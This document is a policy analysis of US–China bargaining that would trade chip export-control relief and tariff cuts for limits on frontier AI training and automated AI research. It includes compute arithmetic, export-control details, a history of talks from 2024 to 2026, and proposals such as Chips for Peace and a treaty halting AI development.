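# Trading export-control relief and other concessions for limits on advanced AI in US–China bargaining

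## What would be exchanged, and why anyone would pay for restraint

In such a deal, the United States would license more of its advanced AI chips for sale to China, or cut its tariffs on Chinese goods, and China would agree not to train AI models above a fixed size. As of late 2026, the two governments had bargained over chips, tariffs and minerals but had made no such agreement. Restraint here means a limit a state accepts on its own frontier training (training AI models at or beyond the largest scale used so far) or on automated AI research (in which AI systems develop further AI systems), and payment is whatever the other state gives in return.

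A limit would probably have to bind both countries, since neither is likely to hold back while the other trains larger models. But they may not value the limit equally, so one may have to offer the other concessions. If Washington worries more about advanced AI than Beijing does, Beijing can hold out for something extra, even if the limit would benefit it too. The United States is the obvious country to offer concessions, because it controls the chips. However, researchers in both countries put American models roughly six months ahead, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, so an equal limit might hurt American companies more. Beijing could then be the one to offer concessions, such as easier licences for its rare-earth exports.

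### Why compute matters

Compute, the processing capacity that AI runs on, connects the two halves of the bargain. Engineers count it in chips or in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. To train a model, they pass a very large body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correct those numbers after each batch. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or a piece of one):

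training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that figure as a reporting threshold, and the largest training runs today probably exceed it. Doubling both the model size and the data quadruples the computation required, so a chip shortage most constrains developers of frontier models.

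Automated AI research needs chips to run the AI systems that write the code and plan the experiments (running a finished model is called inference). It also needs chips for the experiments themselves, each of which trains or tests another model. A laboratory with twice the chips can run roughly twice as many of these systems, or give them bigger experiments.

Advanced AI depends on engineering as well as chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that could compete with American ones, some observers concluded that US chip controls had failed. Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, thought this was premature, partly because DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. R1 is good evidence that clever engineering can get more out of a given stock of chips, but weak evidence about what a laboratory could do if it had never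 had those chips.

### What the export controls cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the export controls under a 2018 statute. The Biden administration imposed the main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the controls and traced their aim to a speech a few weeks before they were imposed, in which national security adviser Jake Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible".

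The main test for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explained that the principal control covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A lower threshold covers smaller chips with high performance for their size.

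High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. AI companies want so much of it that manufacturers have moved production away from ordinary memory, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). In December 2024 BIS placed controls on this memory, along with 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools. The controls are meant to limit China's ability to make its own AI chips, so relief here could be worth more to Beijing in the long run than a shipment of finished processors. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) mentions reports that Beijing was pressing for relief on memory, which some experts regard as the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington alone cannot deliver full relief on equipment, because some of the critical machines come from Dutch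 and Japanese firms, whose governments have their own controls.

BIS also controls sales to particular companies through its Entity List, which names foreign firms and people the US government considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled goods. Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, are both on the list. It covers only the named parts of a company, and Honor, Huawei's former phone business, avoided the restrictions when Huawei sold it to a Chinese government consortium.

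The controls also apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, including chips from Taiwan. Chinese companies cannot avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in another country, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance in May. Until recently, they could still rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, however, exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign capacity supplies 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22%, as Mint reported. If those estimates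 are roughly right, the value of legal relief depends heavily on enforcement, because Beijing has little reason to make concessions for chips that its companies can get anyway.

### How a licence works

An exporter applies to BIS and describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use. BIS then considers the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure. BIS then records the decision and monitors the exports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's investigative office, reported complaints from officials at the reviewing departments that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied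 that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

An export license application almost always fails under a presumption of denial but has a chance under case-by-case review. For buyers in China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips rated below 21,000 TPP, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under its conditions, total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

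In an exchange, "easing export controls" can mean a higher performance threshold, a more favorable licensing presumption, a larger quota, lighter conditions or the removal of one company from a list. BIS made the January change without advance notice or public comment, as the statute allows, and could withdraw it as quickly. This kind of concession is therefore easy to deliver but hard for Beijing to rely on.

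### Three chips on one scale

Most of the argument over chips concerns three Nvidia products. The H20 is a processor that Nvidia weakened to fit under the American thresholds, the H200 is a full-strength chip from the same generation, and Blackwell is the next generation. The Institute for Progress rated the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20, and a Blackwell chip at about one and a half times the H200's speed in training, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Multiplying the two ratios puts Blackwell at about nine times the H20.

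The ratios are more useful when expressed in training runs. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H200s, or 16,000 TPP each. At 16-bit precision, that is 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. If a chip achieves 40% of its peak over 90 days, which is a rough assumption, it performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing a training run's total operations by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days.

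| Chip | Training power (H20 = 1) | Chips for a 10²⁶-operation run in 90 days | Sale to China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | about 190,000 | possible with a licence |
| H200 | almost 6 | about 32,000 | possible with a licence, case by case |
| Blackwell | about 9 | about 21,000 | barred |

The count for the H20 is theoretical, since coordinating that many weak chips would waste much of their capacity. Blackwell is also no longer Nvidia's best, and the H20 and H200 are now two generations behind the chips that are, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Washington has been firm about restricting chips more powerful than the H200. In late 2025 it refused even the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia had designed for China, as The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reported.

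The quantities approved below that line are already large. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, though Nvidia had delivered none, according to Becher in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. By the arithmetic above, one firm's full allowance could carry out two 10²⁶-operation runs at the same time, while 750 H200s, the threshold for rented capacity, would complete about 2% of one such run in 90 days.

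Measuring chips only by their value for training leaves out inference, which also matters for the exchange. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but left it with plenty of fast memory (96 gigabytes), so the chip is poor for training but good for inference. Automated AI research uses a lot of inference, so a negotiator who offers H20s because they are "only" inference chips may be helping with the activity that the other half of the bargain should restrain.

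### Two kinds of restraint

A cap on training compute is the easier limit to write down. Each government would forbid any training run above, say, 10²⁶ operations. The drafters would have to decide what counts as one run, because developers now spend heavily on further training after the main phase, and a company could split a large project into stages that each fall under the cap. They would also need to revise the number, because a fixed cap restrains less each year as better methods extract more ability from the same number of operations. The main advantage of a cap is that a run of this size is difficult, though not impossible, to hide, since it occupies tens of thousands of advanced chips for months. A cap would also leave existing models in use. That may suit Beijing, whose "AI+" programme, as Rhodium Group describes it, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, logistics and the rest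 of the economy.

A limit on automated AI research would restrict how AI is developed rather than how large a model can be. If AI systems speed up AI research, the better systems that result could speed it up further, perhaps faster than developers can check what they are building or a rival can respond. A limit might require human approval before an AI system starts a training experiment, or restrict the share of a laboratory's compute that goes to AI systems working on AI. Either version is hard to verify, because a data centre running AI systems doing research looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions. American officials already face a milder form of this problem. Their rule on rented chips exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, but Alibaba and ByteDance run such businesses and also build advanced models.

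If an agreement capped only training, a laboratory could use its spare chips for automated research into ways to do more within the cap. If it limited only automated research, human researchers could keep training ever larger models. A serious agreement would therefore probably need some of both, and I expect the research limit to be much harder to agree on.

### Linkage: rewards and penalties

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on a concession on another. A state can offer a reward for agreeing, such as licensing more chips if the other side accepts a training cap, or threaten a penalty for refusing, such as tightening export controls. If the other side accepts the reward, the state that offered it has to give something up. It gives up little if a threat works, but if the threat fails, it has to carry it out or lose credibility.

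The two countries have already traded export-control relief, though for minerals and not for AI restraint. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rhodium Group calls such measures "transactional" controls, which a government imposes to use in bargaining. It contrasts them with "foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking equipment, which are meant to hold back China's own chip production. Officials do not always agree on which controls belong in which category. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had allowed H20 sales in return for rare-earth magnets, shortly after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no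 such trade. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment should not be negotiable.

Whether an offer counts as a reward also depends on each side's no-deal outcome, meaning what it expects to happen if talks fail, because it will judge any offer against that. Suppose Washington offered licences for rented chips in Malaysia in return for a training cap. An American official would see a concession, but a Chinese official would remember that Alibaba could rent those chips legally until November, and might see an offer to lift a penalty in exchange for the cap.

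### Three attitudes to AGI

How much a government wants in return for restraint depends on what it thinks it would lose by holding back. The common phrase "caring about AGI" makes this hard to judge because it can mean expecting AGI soon, wanting to have it first, or fearing it, and none of these implies the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

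A government that expects AGI soon and wants to have it first, without much fear of it, will see restraint as a large sacrifice, and perhaps no number of chips would persuade it. If the same government also strongly feared that people would lose control of such systems, it might accept a mutual limit without getting anything in return, or even make concessions to secure one. A government that thinks AGI is decades away could promise not to build it in exchange for small concessions, since it would think it was giving up little, but the other side would then have to ask how much the promise was worth. A state that fears only its rival's AGI may simply want to win, unless it expects to lose, in which case a limit on both sides becomes attractive.

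Official language is a poor guide to these attitudes. When Sullivan says that frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages, he shows that he wants the United States to be ahead, but not that he thinks AGI is close or dangerous in itself. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced its rule on rented capacity as a measure about "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but these chips run today's models, and since September the US government has used the word for AI in general in its talks with China. Beijing's interest in spreading AI through industry is equally ambiguous, because its leaders may doubt that AGI is near or may want both AGI and widespread industrial use.

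Whether the exchange is realistic therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the less concerned side, meaning the state that expects to gain less from a mutual limit, could demand concessions in return for accepting one, or would accept it anyway after considering the alternative. The second is whether Washington and Beijing could win the necessary domestic approval for a deal that would leave both governments better off, if such a deal exists.

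## How chips and AI safety have been handled in US–China talks since 2024

The earliest known attempt to link chip controls to AI safety came from Beijing. At the two governments' first formal talks on AI risk, held in Geneva in May 2024, American officials wanted to discuss dangerous systems, while Chinese officials wanted to discuss chip controls. Over the next two and a half years, the governments exchanged concessions on several export controls and eventually agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks, but they have not publicly combined the two subjects in one bargain.

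### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in Woodside, California, the previous November. Washington sent technology officials, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, a diplomat whose foreign ministry department handles relations with North America, led the Chinese side. Beijing's choice of Yang may explain part of what followed, since someone in his job would naturally treat American AI policy as one more dispute with Washington.

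The Americans had announced before the talks that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (May 2026) that the Chinese delegates dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Former Biden administration officials went further in the Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), saying that Beijing tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the controls.

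Complaints about chip controls are routine in diplomacy, but demanding relief as a condition would link the controls to the AI talks. The evidence that China set such a condition comes from American officials. Beijing's public account of the meeting recorded its objections to American restrictions but no condition. Neither account mentions any limit on training or research that China would accept in return. If there was an offer, it seems to have been further talks in exchange for relief from the controls.

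Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They had some reason to, since the administration was asking China to discuss limits after setting out in 2022 to widen the US lead over it.

The two sides made more progress on a narrower subject in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control also includes early-warning sensors, communications and the software that prepares options for a leader, and either country could use AI in all of these while a human makes the final decision. The leaders set up no means of checking compliance.

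The Lima statement brought China no relief from export controls, and neither government is known to have received anything else in return for it. Sixteen days after the statement, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, and Beijing retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Both sides could make the statement without a concession in return because neither is known to have wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas a cap on frontier training would require both to give up much more.

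Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. By his account it was not very interested, and for more than a year the two governments bargained over chips without discussing AI safety.

### New controls, quickly traded away

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Beijing's release of rare-earth magnets may have been a separate concession in exchange for the chips, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent contradicted each other on whether it was. The 15% share raised little money because Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

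Beijing applied its own pressure in April 2025 by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, some of which are used in magnets for electric motors, aircraft and missiles. The requirement slowed supplies to American manufacturers, and Washington responded with new restrictions, including some on chip-design software. That summer Washington lifted the software restrictions, only weeks after imposing them, in exchange for magnets.

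Until late September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October, Beijing broadened its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does over goods made abroad with American technology. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

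Trump and Xi settled the dispute with a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. Beijing suspended its October rare-earth controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. Both sides suspended port fees on each other's ships. The truce did not address AI development.

The affiliates rule was a month old when Washington suspended it, and the Chinese controls were three weeks old. Each government had something to concede largely because it had just imposed new restrictions. Beijing gave up slightly more on the measures directly connected with chips. In November 2025 it also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which it had imposed in retaliation for the US controls of December 2024, but those US controls stayed in force.

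### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS wrote the licensing rule in January. The government collects its share as a tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, and the importer pays the 25% when they enter the United States.

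Most earlier concessions had restored a recent status quo, but this one covered the H200, a chip far above the performance limits that had applied to China since 2022. Trump said that Xi had responded positively, but neither leader announced any Chinese commitment in return. Washington took revenue for licences that it might have offered in exchange for a limit on Chinese AI development.

The licences covered roughly 750,000 chips, enough to carry out more than twenty 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, but few of the chips seem to have arrived. Beijing at first resisted the sales, then let a small number of companies buy capped quantities, and the delay contributed to a $400 million charge for Nvidia's unsold H200s in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times. In mid-November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China because of Beijing's import restrictions,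 according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

The H200 is thus a poor guide to what Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. Washington had already granted the licences, so Beijing had no need to offer anything for them, and it did not want Chinese companies to use them freely. Beijing might respond differently to an offer of memory or chipmaking equipment, which would help China's own industry instead of competing with it.

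### Beijing in May and Washington in September

The American attitude to AI talks changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, a senior administration official compared the proposed channel to those the two countries already have in other sensitive areas, and said they had yet to decide how formal it should be.

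The Beijing summit set up a Board of Trade, through which the two governments have since proposed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), described these as non-strategic imports, including some farm products on the Chinese side and mostly consumer goods on the American side. The board therefore has no obvious authority over advanced chips, and anyone who wanted to include chips in a wider bargain would have to go through the leaders or their chief negotiators.

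Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks. Trump and Xi also extended the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

Export controls hardly came up. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended the meeting in New York, said nobody had raised them in the AI talks. He also told CNBC that the American side had taken "off the table" all controls "that are national security issues", as The Korea Times reported. The Chinese foreign ministry listed eight results of the summit, including the AI dialogue, but did not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the silence strange because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden.

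Greer's statement shows that Washington did not offer the main chip controls in September, but it does not rule out a later offer. He was describing one week of trade talks. Governments also choose which controls to call national security issues, and the administration had already traded some controls that it had justified on those grounds, including the restrictions on chip-design software.

The Geneva talks stalled when Beijing brought up the chip controls, and in September 2026 the two sides agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel without discussing them. This looks like evidence for keeping AI safety apart from chips, but other things had also changed. Mythos had frightened both governments, the truce had calmed relations, and Chan thought Beijing had grown more confident in its own chips. The agreement was also modest. An incident channel obliges a government to talk after something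 has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what laboratories can train. Separate talks may be enough to reach that kind of agreement but not to produce a cap.

### A new chip rule before the Shenzhen summit

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS announced its rule on rented computing capacity, which took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule departed from BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules. It limits how much capacity data centres can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. It also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and meets certain conditions.

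According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts linked data centres together to prevent evasion, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. An operator also needs a licence if it bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future purchases.

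Much of China's supply depends on such data centres. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that American chips would still provide about 65% of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that rented abroad, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). If so, the rule affects roughly 30% of the compute that Chinese companies would otherwise have. The estimate is compatible with a forecast by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, because the two figures measure different things. TrendForce's covers one year's sales inside China, while the Institute for Progress counted everything that Chinese companies use, including chips installed earlier and chips in other countries.

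BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the unusual wording as a sign of disagreement among the departments. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads both the trade talks and the AI talks with He Lifeng, so he could discuss both relief from the rule and restraint on AI if Washington decided to offer one for the other, though no official has suggested doing so.

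China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Neither government has published such an understanding, but one may exist, since Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, had said in September that Beijing was probably seeking assurances against new controls. Either Washington broke a private promise or the two sides understood their agreement differently, and an AI deal with unwritten terms would carry both risks.

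### What the leaders agreed about AI in Shenzhen

After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At a press conference the next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

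Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, he described a narrower rule, under which no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The broader rule would require a human to take part when a drone chooses a target, but the narrower one might let the drone choose alone if a commander had approved the operation as a whole.

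The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), confirms neither claim. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view and does not mention guardrails or military decisions. The readout does record a joint agreement on a plan of action for what Beijing calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", so the absence of one on AI is unlikely to be a matter of style.

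The American evidence consists of interviews and remarks to reporters. The White House did not answer a request for further comment before Frudd's article appeared. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The leaders probably discussed human control in general terms, since both sides reported some version of it. The claim that they accepted a rule on military decisions depends on Bessent's account and is much weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

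Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow measures to control or stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, which he considered unrelated to competition. He was right, because a country could keep humans in charge of every weapon and still train the largest models in the world.

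The September agreements also remained unfinished. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja.

### Blackwell in two or three years

While in Shenzhen, Trump also told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", when something better had replaced them. He called the H200 old and predicted that Blackwell would be obsolete in another year, as The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reported. In early December he said China should not have two forthcoming Nvidia chips that would surpass Blackwell, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026).

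Together the remarks amount to a policy of selling China chips that are a generation or more behind. This lets Washington keep an advantage while Nvidia earns money from older products. It also makes Blackwell chips less useful in bargaining for limits on AI, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions for chips it expects to get by waiting. Washington could still offer to sell them earlier, but the offer would be worth only the Blackwell's advantage over the H200, about 50% more training speed per chip, for the years China would otherwise have waited.

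Beijing could not rely on the promise in any case. Trump's term ends in January 2029, near the start of the period he mentioned, and the next president could refuse the licences. Congress was also considering a bill that would bar Blackwell sales for at least 18 months.

### Minerals and tariffs before Miami

China's suspension of its minerals ban was due to end on 27 November 2026. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry extended it three days earlier, to 27 January 2027. The suspended clause would in principle bar all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and require stricter checks on graphite exports. American manufacturers would struggle to replace the gallium because China produces 99% of the world's primary supply.

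When China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports, it left other restrictions in place. Exporters still need ordinary licences, and Beijing still forbids sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Triolo had expected Beijing to answer any new American control with tighter rare-earth restrictions, but it did not do so in the first weeks after the November rule. By extending the suspension for two months instead of a year, Beijing preserved the truce while keeping the threat of reinstating the ban.

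China did impose other export controls. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), published by the German investor site aktiencheck.de, reports that on 30 November the Chinese government announced licence requirements for exporting certain walking and wheel-legged robots from 29 December, and that restrictions on selected AI and biotechnology products were expected to follow. It is unclear whether Beijing meant these controls as retaliation, but they give it something new to trade. Both governments had built up similar leverage before earlier rounds of talks.

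Washington also used tariffs as leverage. HK01 reported that within a week of Trump's return, Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity and threatened to raise it to 40% if trade talks failed. It could not apply the tariff before a public hearing on 25 January, so the proposal served at first as a threat. Washington also complained that China had not made rare earths as easy to obtain as it had promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

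As of early December, the truce had been extended only once. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but this may have meant only that they would observe it until it expired. Reuters reported that Trump and Xi would decide the truce's future and the final tariff cuts at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI regulation was reportedly also on their agenda.

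The deadlines after Miami fall close together. The truce ends on 10 January, the minerals suspension ends on 27 January, and data centres must have their licences by 17 February. BIS is also accepting comments on its rule until 19 January and could revise it afterwards. This timing would make it convenient to include relief from the rule in a longer truce, but the record suggests that Washington would ask for minerals or farm purchases in return before it asked for limits on AI.

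### What each side received

The table lists the main exchanges and the AI commitments that came with them. The return column also shows who paid, because Nvidia did in two cases.

| Date | What Washington did | Return | Commitment on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Dropped licences for chip-design software | Rare-earth magnets, from Beijing | None |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | 15% of revenue, from Nvidia; magnets from Beijing, by Lutnick's account | None |
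| October 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule and cut tariffs | Suspended rare-earth controls and soybean purchases, from Beijing | None |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed H200 sales case by case | 25% of proceeds, from Nvidia | None |
| September 2026 | Extended the truce by two months | The same extension, from Beijing | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Tightened access to rented chips | Two more months without the minerals ban, from Beijing | Undefined guardrails; a military understanding that only Washington has described |

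No row shows a public deal that traded chip controls for a limit on AI development. September comes closest, because the two governments announced AI commitments and a longer truce in the same week. They could have privately made one depend on the other, but Greer denied that the AI talks touched on controls, both sides had their own reasons to want an incident channel, and neither the dialogue nor the channel limits AI training. November looks even less like a trade, since Washington tightened its controls in the same week that it claimed progress on AI.

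The Trump administration has been willing to trade relief that its predecessor would probably have refused, so an objection in principle to trading controls is not the main obstacle to a deal for restraint. But it has mostly traded recent restrictions and kept the core controls on chipmaking equipment and the best chips. If that pattern holds, the rule on rented capacity would be easier to offer than the 2022 controls.

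Most of the exchanges with Beijing were also temporary, and either government could reverse its side within days. That arrangement works better for minerals, where Beijing can stop shipments if Washington restores a control, than for limits on AI training, because a Chinese laboratory that had already trained a model with its new chips would keep the model if the deal collapsed. The two governments disagree about whether Beijing has delivered on minerals even though American companies can count the shipments as they arrive, and a promise not to train a model would be much harder to check.

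## Proposals to link the two, and the case for keeping them apart

The detailed proposals for linking chip relief to limits on AI come from outside government. Some researchers would supply chips only to countries that regulate AI, and others have drafted a treaty to halt AI development. The head of one leading AI company wants to coordinate with China while keeping the chip controls, and some supporters of pausing AI development would relax the controls first to build trust. Other policy researchers would keep chips out of AI talks.

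### Chips for countries that regulate AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies form a club of countries that regulate their frontier AI developers and deny advanced chips to countries that do not. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would also share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise gain little, and use export controls to keep dangerous systems from non-members. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

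To join, a government would have to make its frontier developers meet common safety standards. One standard would probably require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the scheme would not restrict models that had none. An international body and other members would check that each government enforced the standards. In return, members would have access to chips, and some would also receive cheap use of AI models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe describes these benefits as compensation for the burden of regulation and specifies what would end them.

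He designed most of the benefits for poorer countries. He left open whether China could join, since he built the club around the United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. But he thought the club would be much weaker without China if China built its own chip industry. That gives Beijing a reason to wait, because as its chips improve, exclusion hurts it less and its membership becomes more valuable to the others.

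As an offer to China, the scheme has two weaknesses. The standards cover safety but not model size, so Washington would get better testing, while a Chinese laboratory that met the standards could use its new chips to train larger models than before. Only the United States could use expulsion as a penalty, because China could not cut it off from chips that American companies design and Taiwan manufactures. Beijing would need a threat of its own, such as withholding rare earths, to hold Washington to the same rules.

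O'Keefe also warns that a country could accept chips or model weights (a trained model's parameters) and then leave the club and keep them. Computing capacity in an American data centre avoids this problem because the supplier can switch it off, but Beijing would therefore value it less.

In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a related scheme that would certify whole jurisdictions and deny AI inputs such as chips to those that failed. Certification makes the condition clearer, since a country either has its certificate or does not. But it could also make the penalty hard to use. If one careless lab could cut off chips to every company in China, the certifiers would face great pressure to overlook the lab's failings.

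Washington could try a smaller version without a treaty. BIS already attaches conditions to H200 licences, and it could require the buyer to publish safety tests of its models. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported such results with any release over the past year, according to a count by the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The condition would therefore require something many developers don't already do. But Beijing has already limited purchases of the H200 and could easily stop its companies from accepting American terms.

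### A joint halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would stop developing more capable general AI and press other countries to do the same.

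The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list, while smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, so that a laboratory could not get around the ban by continuing to improve an old one. DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, so neither country could legally repeat a training run of that size.

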